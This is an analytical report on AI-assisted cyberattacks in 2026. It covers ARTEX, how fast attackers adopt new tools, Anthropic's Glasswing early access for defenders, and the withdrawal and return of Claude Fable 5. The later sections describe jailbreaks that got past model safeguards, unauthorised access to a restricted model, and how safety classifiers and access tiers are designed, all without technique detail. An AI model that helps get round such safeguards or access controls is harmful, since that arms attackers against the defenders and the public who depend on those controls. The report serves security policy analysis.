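Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, as zero-days in late August 2026. Security researchers then used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise began tracking a campaign in which attackers hit hundreds of organisations with exploits they had probably built with AI. In one case they gained full administrative control of a network within minutes of getting in.

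Four days is fast but has precedents in Mandiant's figures for 2023. The number of organisations hit is more unusual, although Clop reached thousands through MOVEit with no known help from AI.

Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI could explain some of the increase, but the count doesn't separate exploits written with AI from the rest. A single month's count is also noisy, and defenders who use AI may be catching attacks they would once have missed. Markovic adds that defenders now have to sort through many AI-written exploits that don't work.

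### ARTEX

ARTEX offers the best measurement of the delay between a tool's release and its use by attackers, because its release date is roughly known and many people ran it where outsiders could count them. A Chinese engineer who uses the name Autumn-27 released it publicly in July 2026 to help organisations with their defences. It has no AI model of its own. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) explains that users connect whichever model they like, and ARTEX then creates agents that specialise in different parts of an attack. The FBI says ARTEX can complete an intrusion in a few hours.

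According to an FBI alert of 13 November, attacks with ARTEX began in August or earlier, so attackers took it up within two months of its release and perhaps within days. They were also among its earliest users. People run ARTEX from control panels that are often visible on the internet, and fewer than ten new ones appeared each week in August. Unless many more were hidden, ARTEX had only a few dozen users when the attacks began.

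Criminals began using the tool ARTEX within weeks of a state-backed group, according to two Microsoft reports. In October, *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) linked ARTEX to the state-backed group Storm-0940. The group used it to speed up an attack involving ConnectWise, a company whose software helps other firms manage their computers, and then misused application credentials in Microsoft 365 systems. *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that the criminal group Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against financial organisations the same month.

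By 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups, including Chinese and North Korean state hackers, that were using the tool to speed up work they already did, such as searching networks for weaknesses and attacking passwords. This fits the expectation that well-resourced actors move first, but Microsoft's list is biased towards them because investigators can recognise a group they have followed for years much more easily than a first-time attacker.

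The most prominent victims were American government agencies. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that hackers believed to have used ARTEX got into a system where the CIA and at least two other spy agencies analyse public material. No classified information was at risk. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early December, US officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible. Some officials and experts also linked the tool to break-ins at the Agriculture Department and an FBI crime database. It remained unclear how serious the breaches were.

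Dakota Cary told the New York Times that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy" a better tool. But ARTEX usually exploits known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, so it adds little to what a state could already do. Officials thought AI had let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. ARTEX probably increases the number of attempts much more than the harm from each success. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes offensive cyber tools, said users sacrifice stealth and depth for speed.

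### What happened after the tool's removal

Autumn-27 took ARTEX off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, saying that malicious use went against the tool's purpose. Someone posted an English translation there the same day. By 24 November, users had made more than 6,900 copies of it.

Researchers at the security company Intezer counted every ARTEX console visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November (The Hacker News, *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, 2026).

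| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Consoles seen in the whole period | 8,427 |
| First seen after the removal | 7,596 (90%) |
| New consoles per week in August | Fewer than 10 |
| New consoles per week after the removal | 900–1,300 |
| Online in the last week | About 4,200 |
| Median time a console stayed reachable | 8 days |

The removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but the numbers don't show that it made the spread faster. Another 831 consoles appeared before the removal, and since so few appeared in August, most of these must have dated from September and early October, when use was already growing quickly. Microsoft's reports and the FBI alert then brought the tool a lot of publicity, which could explain much of the later growth.

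The number of consoles is also much higher than the number of attackers. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice, and many of the consoles belonged to researchers or to teams that test their own organisation's security. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports a separate count of more than 1,400 exposed copies by early November, at least a tenth of which were running alongside other malicious tools. If a tenth of Intezer's consoles belonged to attackers, attackers had more than 800. Neither count includes attackers who hid their consoles.

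Attackers also used a second Chinese tool, CyberStrikeAI. The security company ThreatBook then discontinued the public version, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies remained available. Withdrawing a public tool, like withdrawing an open-weight model, does not remove existing copies. The developers of the models behind these tools can still close an attacker's account, but the attacker can then connect a different model.

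### Are attacks with AI still rare?

In April 2026, Unit 42's *Fracturing Software Security With Frontier AI Models* found that incidents involving AI were still "a very small percentage" of the threats Unit 42 tracked. This finding is somewhat more credible because Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company with a commercial interest in the threat seeming large. Unit 42 named only a few large campaigns, including GTG-1002 and one that Amazon had reported. It expected attacks to become faster and more numerous as the newest models reached the public.

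By September, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was saying that people should assume every attacker uses AI "in some capacity", according to ITPro. This is compatible with the earlier statement because the two cover different things. An attacker who asks a chatbot to improve a scam email is using AI in some capacity, but an investigator may never learn of it or classify the attack as an AI incident.

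Unit 42's finding is probably out of date on the number of attacks, but it may still hold for the share of all attacks that involve AI. Since April, researchers have linked ARTEX to scores of attacks on businesses, and the PaperCut campaign alone hit hundreds of organisations. Scores of known ARTEX attacks over several months are still few compared with ordinary cybercrime worldwide. Google and Microsoft have mostly described individual cases and groups, so their reports don't show what fraction of all attacks involves AI. The evidence doesn't support a figure, but attacks run largely by AI agents are probably still a minority, and a fast-growing one.

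### The known delays

The table gives the longest delay consistent with the evidence for each case.

| Tool | First release | First known hostile use | Longest delay | Actor and result | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022, public | Late December 2022 | About 4 weeks | Forum users; simple malware, no known victims | Researchers read criminal forums |
| Claude Code | February 2025, limited preview | By August 2025 | About 6 months | A criminal; data theft from at least 17 organisations | Anthropic investigated misuse of its model |
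| Claude Code | February 2025, limited preview | Mid-September 2025 | About 7 months | GTG-1002; a few break-ins among about 30 targets | Anthropic noticed suspicious activity |
| Unknown model | Unknown | By May 2026 | Unknown | Criminals; a zero-day exploit, perhaps never used | Google analysed the script |
| Unnamed coding chatbot | Unknown | April–June 2026 | Unknown | Suspected criminal; thousands of stolen credentials | Mandiant investigated a break-in |
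| Several models, through exploit_agent | Unknown | By November 2026 | Unknown | Russian-speaking operator; stolen data | The operator left a server exposed |
| ARTEX | July 2026, public | August 2026 or earlier | About 2 months | States and criminals; scores of attacks | Security companies and the FBI investigated attacks |

These delays depend on what counts as hostile use. Gaining unauthorized access, as some people did with Claude Mythos Preview, or bypassing safeguards, as in the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, does not by itself harm a third party. The ChatGPT delay would be much longer if measured to the first serious attack.

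The measured delay also depends on which release date is used. Attackers took at most two months to adopt ARTEX, but the models they connected to it may have been public for longer. A new model may therefore cause little trouble at first and much more once somebody builds a convenient tool around it. Like Mandiant's averages, the table leaves out anything that attackers aren't known to have used.

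### Why the true delays may be shorter

A known delay has two parts:

known delay = true delay + time before the earliest evidence

The known delay between a release and its first use by attackers is an upper bound, because attackers may have started before anyone noticed. If attackers began using Claude Code a week after its release and Anthropic noticed six months after release, the known delay would be six months. Later investigation can shorten it, as Kroll's search of old MOVEit logs did, but investigators can't do this for a model that an attacker ran privately and then deleted.

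Much of the evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. The operators of exploit_agent and Recon left servers exposed, and the criminals with the zero-day exploit didn't remove the model's comments from their script. More careful attackers would have escaped notice in all three cases. ARTEX is also hard for victims to detect because it runs on the attacker's server and leaves no copy on their computers.

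Each developer can watch only the use of its own models. In February 2026, three months after Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents. Attackers disguise their use of commercial models by going through resellers and creating accounts automatically. Google suspects that a Chinese-linked group called UNC6508 has also run open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no model developer could see its prompts.

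Publication adds further delay. Google's September report covered April to June, so the public learned of those attacks between ten weeks and five months after they happened. On that schedule, if someone misused a model on the day it was released in October 2026, the public might not have heard about it by early December, even if Google noticed at once.

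## Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

Attackers and defenders get access to most tools at about the same time. Anthropic tried to avoid this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything as good. The value of this plan, called Project Glasswing, depends on how much defenders fixed before attackers caught up.

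### What the model could do

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the claims Anthropic made about the model in April. Anthropic said that the model, working without human help, had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and had combined several flaws into a single attack. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's main page for the programme, put the total at thousands of zero-days, using the term in its wider sense of any flaw without a patch.

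Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the clearest improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attacks on both of AISI's simulated networks, although it completed the second in only three of ten attempts. These networks have no active defenders, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

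In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group treated finding a flaw and building an exploit for it as separate abilities, and reached a different conclusion about each.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about building exploits, into a single score. By that measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics who had called the two models equal were relying on results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

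The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 2.42 times the 2025 level in April and 3.62 times in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were searching much harder than before. If the organisations had tripled their spending on searches (an invented figure), they would have found only about a fifth more flaws per dollar in May.

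Results varied by program. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model reported five problems, but only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier AI tools. The two results are compatible, since a new tool has less left to find in code that people have already searched with similar tools.

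Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Claude's severity ratings were still far from reliable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

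For hostile actors, getting better at building exploits matters more than getting somewhat better at finding flaws. The professionals in Ablon and Bogart's records typically needed about three weeks to build an exploit. A dormant actor without their skill might never have built one, even with a list of flaws to work from.

### Who got access

Anthropic first gave access to about 50 partners. These were launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic gave partners free credits to use the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

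On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many supply software to other organisations, and some are in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

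OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also gives defenders early access to advanced models so they can find and patch flaws. The two programmes overlapped, which is another reason Epoch AI could not attribute the jump in recorded flaws to Mythos Preview alone.

### From a finding to a fix

Partners search their own code and can fix the flaws they find. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Flaws in those projects go through more steps before they are fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, describes those steps.

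Anthropic or an outside security company first reproduces the problem and reassesses its severity. If it is real, they check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic normally waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to install it. Until then, its public list gives only an identifier for each flaw, not the project's name.

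By 22 May the model had reported 6,202 flaws in these projects that it rated high or critical, and human reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. About 91% of those checked were real, and the reviewers also rated 62% high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

The next table covers open-source flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the May counts from Anthropic's dashboard. The later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) and Garrity.

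| Date in 2026 | Found by the model | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 202 or 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | Unclear | 217 |
| 30 November | – | 5,087 | 629 |

The patch counts conflict because Anthropic keeps more than one record. In September, its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk. The November figure of 217 also comes from the ledger, and it led to headlines such as *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That count is almost certainly too low, since VulnCheck had tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic by then.

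By the end of November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. This is a fairer measure of the fix rate than dividing 217 by 37,966, which gives 0.6%. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that the model has found and nobody has checked, and maintainers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about.

The partners' own numbers are much larger. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic later used a survey of some partners to put the total at 129,000 or more verified flaws of all severities between April and July. It estimated that the true impact was at least five times higher. But these are counts of flaws found, and attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone fixes it.

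### The slowest step

People check and patch flaws much more slowly than the model finds them. In May, Anthropic called human checking "the rate limiting step", and it had reported only 7% of the flaws the model had found. By the end of November it had reported more than three times as many, but about 4,500 of those had no confirmed patch. The longest queue that Anthropic can't shorten by itself is now with the maintainers, some of whom had already asked it in May to send reports more slowly.

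Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws that already have a patch, which leaves out the slowest cases. If it covered every flaw, maintainers should have patched far more than 75 of the 530 by then, unless Anthropic had reported nearly all of them in the previous few days.

Companies that fix their own code are faster. Anthropic's Claude Security tool searches a customer's code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with a public model less capable than Mythos Preview to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Their staff knew the code and could change it without asking anyone else. Anthropic's budget looks poorly matched to the problem of fixing open-source code, because it committed 25 times as much in credits for using the model as in donations to open-source security. The credits can pay for writing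 patches as well as finding flaws, but a volunteer still has to review each patch.

In October Anthropic tried to bypass its own checking queue. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service that sends unchecked reports directly to projects that ask for them. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Of 34 published reports to curl, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

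These delays are risky because other people may find the same flaws in the meantime. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670. Garrity thinks other people found many of these flaws while they waited in the queue. Some of the duplicates may be the model reporting the same flaw twice, but maintainers had patched at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same flaws. Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, which will put maintainers under more pressure.

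VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws, and Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The evidence doesn't settle whether it did, because attackers ignore most published flaws whoever finds them, and attacks would also be rare if maintainers were fixing the flaws in time, as Anthropic hopes.

### Three ways to control access

Glasswing is an example of differential access. This approach starts from the observation that a developer can't keep a capability forever from attackers, who may steal a model, build their own or wait for an open-weight one. If the developer also keeps it from defenders, attackers may end up with better tools than they have.

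| Approach | Who gets the model | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | The added risk is low, or open-weight models can already do the same | Attackers get it too |
| Manage access | Vetted users, with controls on what each can do | The risk is moderate and many defenders could benefit | Checks and controls are complicated to run |
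| Deny by default | A few defenders, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments | The model gives its users abilities close to a leading state's | Most defenders go without |

To choose which defenders get access first, a developer measures what the model can do for attack and defence, and considers what others might build on top of it. It then decides what to protect and which defenders could help most. It considers how much depends on each defender's security, and whether the defender can use the model competently and keep it safe. The more dangerous the model, the more competent a defender has to be to receive it.

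That last condition is a problem because the organisations with the most to lose are not always the most competent. A water company may serve a million people but have only two working on computer security. Under the theory, these organisations get help indirectly, through the companies that supply their software or manage their security. In the most restrictive version, one trusted body keeps the model and uses it to test other organisations' defences.

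Choosing who gets access offers little protection unless the developer also keeps controls in place afterwards. The developer needs to know who is using each account, limit what that account can do and watch for misuse.

Glasswing began close to the "deny by default" end, giving access to about 50 organisations. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by another think tank, IAPS, described it as access for "a few major technology companies". Anthropic has since moved towards managed access. Its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October, has three tiers for vetted security professionals. The first is for defensive work such as analysing malware. The second adds authorised test attacks on an organisation's own systems. The third has the fewest safeguards and is open to a few organisations that test safety systems.

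Anthropic tested these controls on 50 simulated attack tasks with the model Claude Opus 5.5. An ordinary user could complete none of them. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks for a user in the first tier and none for a user in the second. The second-tier user completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards, so an attacker who got into that tier would have practically the full model. Most of the protection therefore depends on Anthropic's judgement of who belongs in the second tier.

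### Outsiders on the first day

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that, despite the access restrictions, a handful of people in a private online forum had got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had been using it regularly for the two weeks since. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person who knew about the group and wanted to stay anonymous.

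This was a failure of access control. The group could reach a model it had no right to use, without having to get the model to break its rules. Each additional employee or account with access is another possible way in, and a list of 50 organisations includes many more than 50 people. Partners could also use the model through Anthropic's own service or any of three large cloud platforms.

The group reportedly did no hacking with the model, so the incident is weak evidence about how quickly hostile actors would misuse a new capability, but it is better evidence about who could get access. If a few forum members could get access on the first day, a foreign intelligence service that wanted the model could plausibly have done so too, and would have been much less likely to talk to a journalist. No public evidence shows that an intelligence service got access.

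Restricted release still has value despite the leak, because a few unauthorised users can do far less than the whole world could, and Anthropic can close their accounts. A partial leak may still be serious if it reaches a group like Clop, which needed only one exploit to steal data from thousands of organisations.

Adding partners raises the risk of a leak, as it does with software warnings. If each partner had a 1% chance of leaking, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the best tools. With that many users, some attackers would certainly gain access, so safety would have to come from safeguards and monitoring.

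### How long the head start lasted

Defenders' head start over hostile actors with no special access probably ended when an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic released a public model of the same class as Mythos, Claude Fable 5, in June, but an attacker would have to get around its safeguards.

In July, AISI compared open-weight models with older closed ones on short cybersecurity tasks and on its simulated networks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that the result did not show how quickly open-weight developers could match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

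The Chinese company Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined score and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap is shorter for general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated a lag of 93 days at the start of December, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for releases since January. Someone who used the general figure to plan for cyberattacks would underestimate how long defenders' head start lasts.

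GLM-5.3 may have ended Mythos Preview's head start, which would then have lasted about four to five months, from 7 April to August. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

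But GLM-5.3 was probably not as good as Mythos Preview. If Barry was counting back from its release, it matched the best closed models of January or February. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and had reasons to stress the danger of a rival that releases its weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a better match. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview, is slightly better than Preview at cybersecurity. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, seven to eight months after Glasswing began. Adding Barry's six to seven months to 7 April gives a similar date, between early October and early November.

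The best estimate of the defenders' head start is therefore about seven months over an attacker who needed an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview, and four or five months over one who could use a slightly weaker model. The head start may have been much shorter over a state that had its own model or had secretly gained access to Anthropic's.

The organisations that joined on 2 June had two months less lead time, getting access two to three months before the release of GLM-5.3 and five to six months before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Anthropic opened its wider programme to vetted defenders in October, after GLM-5.3 had become available to everyone.

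### Was it long enough to install the patches?

A flaw found during the head start protects users only if they install the patch before the head start ends. If H is the length of the head start, the last useful day for finding the flaw is

H − (v + p + i)

where v is the time to check and report it, p the time to write the patch and i the time users take to install it.

If checking took no time, the patch took two weeks (Anthropic's average) and users needed three months to install it, the whole process would take about 104 days. Many of the IT service providers in ENISA's survey took longer than three months. On this timetable, defenders would have had to find a flaw within roughly the first two to six weeks, by mid-May at the latest, to be ready for GLM-5.3 in August. To be ready for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, they had until between late July and mid-August. The real deadlines were earlier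 because checking took a long time in practice. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 serious flaws.

For software that updates itself, i may be a few days, so the head start was probably very useful. Firefox users had to do little to benefit from Mozilla's 271 fixes. Organisations that test every patch before installing it, or that run software nobody maintains, gained much less.

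Published security fixes can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model had 48 hours for each attempt. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

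The experiment was harder than it looks from those numbers. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. They spent about as much on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page. But a well-resourced actor could manage all of this, and the results fit what Google found on the exploit_agent server.

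Attackers will therefore get the most use out of patches written during the head start after it ends, and a computer still missing a patch from May will be at more risk after August than before. Browsers already update every week, so Ament and colleagues suggest keeping each fix out of public code until it is ready to ship.

A restriction of this kind is temporary, but a few months can be enough to fix the most important software. Some people doubt that the head start mattered much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models were catching up so quickly that nobody could keep these abilities from malicious actors.

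In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made the bolder claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April, since GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month with little sign of change. At the end of October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it" after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software that month had strained the people who respond to attacks. He thought the likely outcome was a costly change in how people maintain software.

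A quiet month after GLM-5.3 is, in any case, poor evidence of what attackers would have done in April. Defenders had been patching with better models since the spring, so attackers in September faced more secure software than they would have in April. Public reports of AI misuse also arrive months late. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the head start, but Lambert's original argument depends on the assumption that it changed nothing.

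### The organisations left out

The most common objection to Glasswing is that it helped those who needed it least. Apple, Google and Microsoft already had some of the best security teams in the world, while a small hospital or a local government had no access and could not have met the security requirements. Glasswing had only about 200 partners even after the June expansion.

Anthropic's main reply is that everyone uses the partners' software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the hospital gets the fix without needing to know how to use the model. Anthropic also says it can't offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone until it has safeguards strong enough to stop misuse, and in June it wrote that no developer had such safeguards. In the meantime it offered smaller organisations weaker help: Claude Security for its business customers, the partners' search tools for qualifying security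 teams, and the Cyber Verification Program.

The reply is convincing for common software that updates itself, but much weaker for hospitals with old equipment or with a program that a local contractor wrote and no partner will ever search. These hospitals also tend to install patches late, so they benefit least from the fixes and are most exposed when attackers study those fixes. More partners would not change that, because the hospitals have too few people to install the patches they already receive.

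## Claude Fable 5: public release, withdrawal and return

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, having decided that its safeguards were now strong enough. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5 the same day. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anyone with an account could now try to reach abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public for two months.

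### How the safeguards work

The most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

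A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, letting through only those that look clearly safe. It calls these extra blocks a "safety margin". The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only tasks that were unlikely to do harm. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

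In July Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block, even for professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
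| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it can look for patterns of misuse afterwards. Stored records make it easier to spot an attacker who splits a harmful job into many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it, but admitted that the policy hurt it with customers. By September, when it released Fable 5.1, it was introducing an alternative for businesses that it said would be as private as storing nothing, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

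Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks, and found none. Anthropic's launch announcement said only that Britain's AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports from the model's documentation that AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within hours and had extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. So Anthropic knew on release day that a skilled team could quickly get past some of the safeguards. It was relying on jailbreaks being narrow or expensive, and on catching anyone who used one.

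### The cost to harmless users

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Hostile users are probably so rare that nearly all of those sessions belonged to people with ordinary purposes. For example, if one session in 10,000 is hostile and the safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions, at least 399 of every 400 sessions they interrupt are harmless.

The effect also varied widely around the average. Someone drafting a contract would hardly notice the classifiers, while a security professional would trigger them constantly. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes being moved to Opus 4.8 just for asking Fable 5 to find research on jailbreaks. Biologists were affected even more, since Anthropic at first sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an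 update had cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. If the update let few dangerous requests through, most of the earlier diversions were unnecessary.

Being passed to Opus 4.8 annoys users much less than a refusal, because they still get an answer from a capable model. This makes a wide margin easier to tolerate, but the fallback does little to help a defender who needs the stronger model to find a difficult flaw.

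### From release to withdrawal

Soon after the release, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* also reports that the company had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous material.

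The key claim came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies some of its computing power and competes with it. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws when it should have declined and, in one case, produce code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

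At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a limited group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.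 Anthropic warned that the new classifier would interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often.

### The legal basis

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The government did not publish its legal reasoning, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says it most likely used the Export Administration Regulations. These rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation, as it had done before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

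Whether the rules cover an AI model depends on what the government says is being exported. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, fit the rules most easily. However, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them alone would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use certain tools for cyberattacks.

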